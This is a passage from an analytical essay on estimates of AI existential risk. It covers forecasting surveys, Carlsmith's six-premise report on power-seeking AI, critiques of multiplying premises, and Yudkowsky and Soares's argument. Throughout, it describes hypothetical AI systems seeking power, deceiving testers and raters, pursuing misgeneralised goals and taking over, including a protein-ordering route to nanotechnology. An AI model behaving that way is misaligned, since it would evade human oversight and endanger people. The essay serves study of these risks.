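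For one question, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. After months of debate, the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, the highest estimate was about a hundred billion times the lowest.

The question was not conditional on anyone building superintelligence, so part of the gap may come from different views about when that will happen. Superforecasters put the chance of general AI by 2050 at only about 20%.

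Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been settled. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, did so by a wider margin. This weakens any argument for low risk that depends on slow progress, but it can't show whether fast progress ends in extinction. Across all the settled questions, the Institute found no clear difference in accuracy between forecasters who were worried about extinction and those who weren't.

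A side experiment showed that the way a question is asked can easily change the answers of people who have no firm opinion. Members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others, who answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events to guide them, gave a median of about 1 in 30 million.

The Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, forecasters and members of the public, and scores their predictions as results come in. In spring 2026 it asked them for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, calls these polls the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone, and concludes that it probably won't but that the odds are worryingly high. But killing 10% of people is a much lower bar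 than extinction. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of such a catastrophe at 12% and superforecasters at 2.1%, roughly four to six times their figures for extinction.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study that used an even lower bar for catastrophe, with examples of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if development continued as usual, but only five did with practical safety measures. Humanity could recover from financial losses on that scale, so we can infer almost nothing about its survival from these percentages.

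### What researchers mention unprompted

All of these surveys asked respondents for the probability of a specified disaster. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London that used an open question instead. In summer 2024 the team obtained 4,260 usable responses from researchers who had recently published AI papers, a response rate of about 8%. Of the 3,718 who answered "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named an existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

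The London team thinks the AI Impacts surveys are badly framed, because researchers have no special ability to predict the things they are asked about, and a single probability hides how uncertain their answers are. AI Impacts also has a particular interest in existential risk. But an open question that lets people name only one worry can't show what they think of the risks they would rank second.

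Both surveys found misinformation a more common worry than runaway AI, so their results are less contradictory than they look. AI Impacts also asked its 2024 respondents how concerned they were about various scenarios over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83% said AI making false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

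But if half of all AI researchers firmly believed that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying or disempowering humanity, more than 3% would presumably name this as their greatest worry. Perhaps many expect it so far in the future that they worry more about deepfakes. It's also likely that some have never thought about the question and gave a figure only because they were asked for one. Such figures are weak evidence about the risk, even when they come from experts on something else.

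### Questions about self-improving AI

Few surveys cover self-improving AI, although the case for a decisive first system depends on self-improvement. In 2016 AI Impacts asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. Half the respondents answered "unlikely" or "quite unlikely", and 29% answered "likely" or "quite likely".

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. This split suggests that a survey's results on this question will depend heavily on how many company researchers it includes. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it can't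 show that opinion has shifted since 2016.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible and 33% somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About a quarter believed AI capable of improving itself already existed. The sample is small, and the terms "plausible" and "major risk" are vague, so these results can't be turned into a probability of a good outcome.

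Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026). Their 10% estimate matches the median that researchers gave in 2024. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about AI risk, so the match should not count as independent support for the figure.

### What the surveys imply about the alternatives

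None of these surveys included a question on whether humanity would do better if emulated or enhanced people came before AI. The informal workshop poll of 2009 did cover the order, and nearly everyone preferred emulation first. AI Impacts came closer to asking about delay in 2024, when it asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

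The 2008 and 2022 surveys allow a rough comparison between AI and other dangers because both asked about the risk of extinction from AI and from all causes combined. If the dangers are independent, dividing the chance of surviving all of them by the chance of surviving AI gives the chance of surviving the rest.

| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | From AI | From all causes | Implied chance from everything except AI |
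|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | 5% | 19% | about 15% |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 6% | about 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 1% | about 0.6% |

The last column is approximate because it treats medians from different questions as though one person held them all, but it shows that the two groups from 2022 disagreed by a factor of eight about the risk from AI and by a factor of five about the risk from everything else. Much of their dispute was therefore about how easily humanity could die out from any cause.

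The last column is also the largest extinction risk from AI that would be worth accepting to escape every other danger until 2100. Using it this way requires an estimate of the risk if a superintelligence is built, and neither survey included that question. If the participants of 2008 thought a superintelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2100, their 5% would mean a 10% risk if it arrived. That is below 15%, so building one immediately would be safer, provided it ended the other dangers. If they thought the chance of arrival was only one in four, the same 5% would mean a 20% risk, and humanity would be safer without it. The two choices would be equally safe if the chance of arrival were about one in three.

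The turning point is about 60% for the superforecasters and 97% for the experts. On the experts' figures, then, humanity is more likely to reach 2100 without superintelligence unless its arrival was almost certain. These comparisons stop at 2100 and count only extinction. A longer horizon would favour AI.

Bensinger's survey comes closest to estimating how much preparation would help. In a note to his first question, he invited respondents to imagine that brain emulation let ten thousand top researchers work on AI safety for 200 subjective years, well before general AI arrived. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse for lack of research on that scale.

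Combining this with the median of 30% for AI that doesn't do what its deployers want gives a rough *p* of 0.7 for AI built without the extra effort and a *q* of 0.9 for AI built with it. Waiting is then better if civilisation has at least a 78% chance of surviving the wait. The figures from 2008 imply about an 85% chance of survival until 2100, and the experts' figures from 2022 imply about 97%, so waiting is better by both sets of figures. But the note also required respondents to assume that emulation changed nothing else in the world, so the calculation leaves out the dangers of emulation itself. The 85% and 97% also cover only the risk of extinction from other causes, and not the chance that somebody builds the AI before the researchers have finished.

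## Carlsmith's estimate from a chain of premises

A survey answer of 5% or 10% comes without any working, so nobody can tell which part of the story the respondent doubted. Another method is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

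The equation is always true. Any error comes from the choice of steps or from the numbers.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone having intended it. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and arrived at about 5%.

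### The six premises

Carlsmith considers what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so he expects such a system to have a reason to seek it. In the table below, a safe system is one that would not seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets.

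| Premise, for the years to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
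| This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He doubted a little that people would have incentives to build AI that plans and understands power, because collections of specialised programs that do neither might do most of the useful work.

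Carlsmith was much less sure that safe AI would be harder to build than unsafe AI. He thought it would be very difficult to make an AI that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need it to avoid seeking power in the circumstances it will meet, and they can limit both its abilities and its surroundings. He expected testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the AI deceived its testers.

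A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid losses that large. Smaller accidents should also have warned them. Carlsmith still put the chance of such losses at 65%, because if safe systems are much harder to build, the least careful developers will probably use unsafe ones and the others will feel pressure to follow. He thought this damage would fall well short of the loss of all human power, but he was far from certain that people would prevent that loss in time. He had thought least about the last premise, which would be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future.

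The 5% allows for the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If they become feasible by then, the figure rises to 7.9%, and if there are also strong incentives to build them, it rises to 9.9%. The 9.9% figure would make *p*, the chance of a good outcome if people build the AI now, at most about 0.90 in the comparison rule. It could be much lower, because Carlsmith left out people misusing AI, forms of misalignment that don't involve seeking power, and anything that happens after 2070. An APS system also doesn't have to be able to improve itself, and Carlsmith put less weight than earlier writers on self-improvement and on a single AI coming to dominate the world.

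In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He gave only the new total, but raising feasibility to 85% and both of the 40% figures to 50% is enough to double the old one, to 10.5%. He later conceded that the report had paid too little attention to the trade-offs an AI would face in deciding whether to seek power. An AI that is likely to fail may have good reason not to try, which would make serious damage less likely.

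### How far the total moves

The next table changes one premise at a time by 15 percentage points and leaves the other five alone.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Total if it is 15 points lower | Total if it is 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| Safety much harder | 40% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
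| Humanity loses power | 40% | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Counts as existential | 95% | 4.3% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six together | | 0.8% | 18% |

A disagreement about any one premise hardly changes the total, but someone slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every premise estimates 23 times the risk that someone slightly more optimistic does. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

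He also doubted the scenario as a whole, because it seemed to him a very specific way for things to go, and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong. Most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI, and he expected this to bias him in ways he could not fully correct.

### What Soares disputed

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve who agreed to publish their comments, and 21 superforecasters added theirs later. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities of loosely defined claims, so reviewers who gave different numbers may also have interpreted the claims differently.

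Nate Soares, a reviewer and later Yudkowsky's co-author, put the chance of catastrophe at 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and thought even that was probably too low. He used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which makes it easy to see where he and Carlsmith differ.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with this one figure from Soares |
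|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| Total | 4.6% | 77% | |

Dates explain very little of the gap. The biggest difference is over what happens once unsafe systems are in use. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there would be few warnings. He also expected governments to waste any they got. He pointed out that COVID-19 cost around ten trillion dollars, and he was confident that it would not end research that makes viruses more dangerous.

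Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had provoked strong reactions. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could easily imagine research bans and threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but thought it unlikely because it would require a narrow range of circumstances.

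Assuming APS systems become feasible by 2070, Soares put the risk at 90% and Carlsmith put it at 7%. But Soares would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070, so much of his pessimism is about AI built soon. In terms of the comparison rule, he expects *q* to be well above *p* if humanity can wait that long.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also thought that Carlsmith's method pushes the answer down, a problem Yudkowsky had already named in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him a 2% chance. Yudkowsky called this a clear example of what not to do. Trump won the nomination. Things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the result alone doesn't prove Silver wrong, but six stages at 50% each multiply to about 1.6%,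 whatever the stages are about.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint, that people fail to properly condition the later probabilities on the earlier stages having happened. When Silver estimated Trump's chances for the spring, he was probably picturing the candidate of August 2015, when he should have pictured one who had already surprised everybody by surviving the early stages.

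Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a safe one, and you think you are equally likely to be in either. Each step is then 50% likely on its own, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, you are probably in the dangerous world, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct chance of catastrophe is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, nearly three times as high.

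A related mistake is to avoid high probabilities because they sound overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that by late March, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which meant something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention. A person who refuses to use figures that high can make anything look nearly impossible by adding more stages. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 61%. If he understated each by ten points out of caution, the true total would be about 13%.

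Soares noticed that giving every premise a 50% chance would yield 1.6% for a chain of six premises and 12.5% for a chain of three, and that Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. He suspected that the length of the chain had produced most of the answer. He tested this by answering the six-premise version himself as well, and his total fell from 77% to 69%. Carlsmith's two versions both give about 5%, which would count against Soares's suspicion if they were independent, but Carlsmith deliberately made them agree.

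His better reply is that some claims require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply several small probabilities. For AI to destroy humanity's prospects, somebody has to build it, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Carlsmith thought reasonable people could doubt each of these for separate reasons. If one underlying factor drives several premises, he would make that factor a premise.

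He could not find many such factors. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. One candidate was that Yudkowsky might be right in general, so that each of his predictions that came true would be a reason to trust the others. Carlsmith also admitted that his chain may have missed a correlation near the end, since a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. Raising his estimate for humanity losing power from 40% to 80% would double the total to about 10%.

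*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make. A long list of ways for something to happen can make it look almost certain. If there are ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each, the overall chance of disaster is 65%. If the true figure for each route is 5%, the overall chance is only 40%, although a five-point error on any one route would seem trivial.

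### Starting from survival

Soares wanted Carlsmith to try breaking survival down into conditions, as he had done with catastrophe. For example, humanity might survive to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%), and researchers work on the problem seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares did not endorse these numbers, but they show how someone moderately uncertain about every condition can end up expecting disaster.

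Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if one or more of the three were missing. If its chance in those cases were 30%, its total chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 46%.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne also start from survival, but they look for things that would each be enough to save humanity. They find four:

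- Technical plateau: scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failing. Each chance is conditional on the failures before it, as with Carlsmith's premises. The table gives the estimates of four of the paper's imaginary forecasters. The last row gives the risk if extremely powerful AI does arrive, using only the figures for alignment and oversight.

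| Chance of saving humanity | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | 6% | 22% | 48% | 66% |
| **Destroyed, if the AI arrives** | 25% | 30% | 72% | 81% |

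The last row is more useful for choosing between AI and its alternatives. The cultural plateau fan gives humanity a 52% chance overall, but much of that comes from the chance that nobody ever builds the AI. If somebody does, the chance of survival is only 28%, so quoting the 52% as a reason to go ahead would be a bad mistake.

The paper concludes that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity still leaves a 20% chance that humanity will face extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then work.

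The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, because the failure of any one of his premises is a way to survive. On his numbers, there is a 48% chance that APS systems are infeasible or that people have little incentive to build them, a 60% chance that safety is not much harder, and a 74% chance that people avoid or contain the damage. Multiplying the chances that these fail (52%, 40% and 26%) gives 5.4%, and his last premise reduces it to 5.1%.

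The starting assumption changes which claims people doubt. Someone who doubts that an AI would seek power, and that it would succeed, may give each claim 40% and end up with a low estimate of the risk. If asked instead whether a ban would hold and whether oversight would work, the same person may give each 20% or less and end up with a high estimate. Cappelen and colleagues chose their starting point partly to shift the burden of proof onto people who dismiss the danger. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes this as assuming that AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. That approach is a good test of an optimist's reasoning, but it is no more neutral than assuming survival.

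The form of the question also matters when every step gets the same 50%.

| Form of the argument | Risk if every step is 50% |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires six things to happen | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe requires four protections to fail | 6.25% |
| Survival requires three things to happen | 87.5% |

To choose between these, one has to decide what catastrophe and survival require. Someone with no view on that can't get an answer by assigning 50% to everything.

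The two estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's ends in 2070, while the philosophers consider a few thousand years. A technical plateau that lasts until 2070 would rule out the catastrophe Carlsmith considers, but if it ends in 2100, it does little to reduce the risk over the philosophers' period. Oversight with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 95% chance of lasting fifty years, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand. The longer period is a large part of why the philosophers are pessimistic about oversight. Another of Carlsmith's reviewers made a similar point, that his report treats success as avoiding a catastrophe for a while, when humanity needs to reach a condition where one is very unlikely.

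Strengthening one of the four protections can also weaken another. The philosophers think a ban would most plausibly follow a serious AI accident, so safety work that prevents accidents may make a ban less likely. If such work raised the alignment fan's figure for oversight from 40% to 45% but lowered the figure for a ban from 20% to 10%, the total risk would rise slightly, from 21.6% to 22.3%. Accidents do harm of their own, and nobody knows how likely any one of them is to lead to a ban, so this isn't a reason to let them happen. The philosophers propose preparing to push for a ban when an accident occurs.

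Leonard Dung, another philosopher, objected that the list may leave out some ways to survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might exist at once, with the aligned ones keeping the others in check. Each omission makes the estimated risk too high, so the method can give only an upper limit. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but thought they had covered most of the plausible ways to survive. A fifth way with a 20% chance of working would lower the moderate optimist's risk only from 6.25% to 5%.

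Carlsmith's total, by contrast, is a lower limit, because an AI could take power without all six of his premises being true. He would add a percentage point or two for this. The two results are limits only if the probabilities that went into them are right, so the truth may not lie between them.

### Ranges in place of single figures

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability, although he was unsure of all of them. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a contest held by the philanthropic Future Fund, used ranges instead. Bates combined them into a large set of simulated forecasts, each with its own risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The risk was below 3% in more than half of the forecasts. Bates's best estimate was 1.6%, and he argued that "means are misleading" for this kind of calculation.

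Suppose that a catastrophe needs two steps, and that each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The typical result is 9%, but the 81% case raises the average to 25%. Using a single figure of 50% for each step also gives 25%. If the steps are independent, replacing single figures with ranges never changes the average. It only shows that most of the risk comes from a few bad cases.

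The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives those bad cases much less influence than an ordinary average does. In the example above, the geometric mean would be 9%. A reader who wrote a summary in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* singled out the step from the spread of results to this figure, and Bates accepted that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds.

If the spread describes one person's uncertainty about the true risk, the headline figure understates the chance of a catastrophe. Bates found a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, and a 33.2% chance that it is below 1%. The cases above 35% contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall chance (0.076 × 0.35), and those between 1% and 35% contribute at least another 0.6. So on Bates's results, the chance of a catastrophe is at least 3.2%, twice the headline figure, and probably a good deal more.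 The headline figure is a geometric mean, which makes more sense for combining the opinions of different forecasters.

The ranges are still useful for deciding what to do next. If humanity is probably in a low-risk world but might be in a very dangerous one, finding out which could be more valuable than a better estimate of the average risk. Bates recommended that funders spend much more on research into this question.

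A critic also pointed out that Bates had varied the numbers but not the chain of steps, which might be wrong too. Bates agreed that the risk of AI causing some kind of disaster was substantially higher than 1.6%, but thought that different steps could raise or lower the risk of his particular scenario. Even moderate doubt about the steps can change so low a figure considerably. Someone who gave Bates's model a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise put the risk at 10%, would arrive at 5.8%.

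## Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain failure

Carlsmith reached a low overall estimate by multiplying several moderate probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares think hardly any of the steps are in doubt once somebody builds a superintelligence. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds one with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

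Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's revised edition of a list Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, he imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks people with that textbook could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He is pessimistic about people who try soon and without it. He would count alignment as solved if there were any survivors, so his estimate is about survival, and the chance of a good outcome can only be the same or lower.

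In 1999, Yudkowsky accepted poor odds from AI because uploading looked even less likely to succeed. He now gives AI built with present methods almost no chance of success, so a worldwide ban followed by genetically enhanced researchers can look like the best plan available, even to someone who doubts it will work.

### How the argument runs

A modern AI system consists largely of billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. During training, a program repeatedly scores the system's output and nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the score. The score depends only on what the system does, so two aims that would lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score, even if the system's makers wanted only one of them.

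*IABIED Book Review* gives a simple example that the book leaves out. Researchers trained an AI to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. The AI learned to play well but with the wrong goal, so when the researchers moved the coin to random places, it still ran to the end and rarely collected the coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who want sweet food and sex, and who now use artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky stresses that these desires served reproduction fairly well until people had the technology to satisfy them in ways that didn't.

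Yudkowsky expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its aims do. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, which training then corrects. But training doesn't correct a bad aim that still leads to good behaviour during training. Human ratings don't solve this problem, because raters make predictable mistakes and a sufficiently capable system could earn high ratings by deceiving them.

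Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that the resulting aims are very unlikely to include human welfare. They imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to delight its users. Once powerful, Mink might prefer strings of nonsense to any conversation with a happy person, much as people enjoy a sweetener their ancestors never tasted.

Yudkowsky argues in *Transcript*, a record of questions put to him after an appearance on the podcast Bankless, that making an AI care a little about humanity is as hard as making it care a lot. He is answering the many people who hope that an AI would care at least a little, since a tiny share of its resources would be enough to keep everyone alive. He compares this to running Windows 11 on a computer only occasionally, which still requires someone to write all of Windows 11. He and Soares add in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement,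 that an AI might preserve people only after editing them to suit itself, or might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world.

An AI with other aims could kill people without hating them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if it uses the world's resources for its own purposes, people tend to die as a side effect. Yudkowsky asks his audience to imagine a billion geniuses connected to the internet and thinking ten thousand times faster than humans. In his usual example, the AI orders proteins from a laboratory by email and persuades someone to mix them, which starts the production of molecular machines. He means this example as a lower limit on what the AI could do. In 1999 he wanted AI to forestall the danger of nanotechnology, which is now his main illustration of how AI would kill everyone.

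The last step explains why he expects people to fail at a problem they could solve in principle. Engineers normally try something, see what goes wrong and try again. With alignment, the attempt that matters is the first one on a system that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. If that attempt fails, nobody is left to try again. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair after launch.

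Yudkowsky thinks earlier experiments are of limited help, because researchers have to train a system where its mistakes are harmless and then rely on its good behaviour where mistakes would be deadly. A weak system never has a real opportunity to overpower its makers, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. He reasons that if deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, about half of the problems will first appear after systems have begun to deceive people.

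Yudkowsky doesn't think developers can avoid the danger by stopping at a weak, safe system, because others will build a stronger one. He expects five more developers to be capable of destroying the world within two years of the first. He argues that someone would have to use AI to stop them all, and that any AI able to do that would itself be dangerous.

### An estimate from proportions

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident of failure even though they say that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want. *IABIED Book Review* explains this with a lottery. Because a player has no idea which number will win, they can be confident of losing. Likewise, the book calls an AI's eventual preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" because very few of the possible preferences are.

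The estimate doesn't come from a survey or from the record of earlier warnings. When a questioner compared Yudkowsky's fears about AI with past fears of nuclear war, Yudkowsky calculated what probability such a record would give. He used Laplace's rule, a standard formula for predicting from a few cases, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. With nuclear weapons as the only earlier case, and no destroyed world so far, the rule gives a one-in-three probability that AI destroys the world. Yudkowsky thought this answer was reasonable only for someone who knew nothing about either technology, and that anyone else should look at how the technologies work.

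Yudkowsky's estimate of even odds in 1999 also reflected ignorance, but he was then considering two possibilities, a kind superintelligence and an unkind one. He now considers all the aims a mind could have, and almost none of them include kindness to humans. Ignorance alone can't justify either way of dividing the possibilities, so the estimate has to depend on what training does.

Suppose that human survival requires an AI to get twenty separate things right. If each is a coin flip, the chance of getting all twenty right is about one in a million. If training gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. The number of ways to go wrong therefore doesn't determine the odds by itself.

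Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers might not need to list every human value. In theory, developers could build an AI that wants to do what people mean, and far fewer things would then have to go right. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider this wholly unrealistic with present methods, especially if companies are racing. They also think it would be hard to keep a very capable AI willing to let people correct it.

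The argument makes disaster nearly certain only if each of its four steps is nearly certain. If each step is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is 66%. For that chance to reach 96%, each step must be about 99% likely. Each of these high probabilities needs good evidence, though refusing ever to assign them would be the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Minds trained on human writing

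Developers begin by training an AI to predict an enormous amount of human writing, rather than picking its aims at random from all possible ones. For this reason, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions the book's first premise. Present systems have to learn very early what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean, so their concepts may be quite human. The essay grants that a system can understand such concepts without being motivated by them.

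Other critics reject arguments from proportions altogether. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting the next point. Counting curves would therefore suggest that a large neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, could never learn anything general. These networks do learn general patterns, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

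This is a good reply to anyone who estimates the odds only by counting goals, but it leaves open which goals training favours. In the coin game, the AI did learn something general, which was to run to the end of the level. Moving the coin around during training helps fix this, but only because the researchers know which two goals they need to distinguish.

In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, another page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human writing improves the odds, but not by enough. They compare the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the spelling corrected, which makes success astronomically more likely but still leaves it hopeless. The comparison assumes that the starting odds are as bad as a monkey's, which their critics deny.

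Yudkowsky and Soares's *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* gives a better answer. An actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say next doesn't become drunk, and would predict less well if she did. Similarly, an AI that predicts and imitates kind people doesn't have to become kind.

The actress analogy shows that imitation is weak evidence of a shared motive. But the actress had a mind and aims of her own before she took the job, while an AI acquires whatever aims it has during training. Developers also then reward one particular character, a helpful assistant, which may shape the AI's own aims as well as the character it plays. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone who expects this should argue for it. That is fair, but their claim of near-certain failure requires an argument that it won't happen.

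Yudkowsky himself sees "a distant glimmer of hope" in human data. To predict people, an AI has to model how they decide, so researchers might locate human values in that model and make them the AI's aim. He says this is difficult because human morality is mixed up with hopes, fears and desires, and isn't a separate part of the mind that a scientist could point to.

Critics also think evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Natural selection could change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. *IABIED Book Review* argues that evolution is still relevant, because developers often train one model to predict human ratings and then use it to train another. Training the first model resembles evolution shaping the brain's reward system,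 and training the second resembles a person learning from those rewards over a lifetime.

### Learning before the first attempt

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky's best-known critic, agrees with much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to the list, he accepted that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup, and that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt.

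He argued that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before then. They can build small versions of alignment failures and try to meet existing standards for understanding a system's inner workings. Deception is one of the problems they can study in advance. If they don't solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they do, they can go on to study those too. So in his view it makes little difference that half of the problems may appear after deception does.

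Even with only one attempt, the odds of success depend heavily on how much earlier work has helped. For example, if five problems remain at the first critical attempt and researchers have a 50% chance of handling each correctly, they succeed 3% of the time. If earlier work raises each chance to 80%, they succeed 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how suddenly dangerous systems will arrive. Yudkowsky expects AI abilities to jump sharply, causing many safeguards to fail at once. Christiano expects systems to become more intelligent gradually, with developers training them along the way, so that good behaviour never has to survive one enormous leap. He argues that before any AI can build deadly nanotechnology, others will have done slightly less impressive things. He adds that a system couldn't easily hide its abilities until the last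 moment, because training selects against systems that don't perform well.

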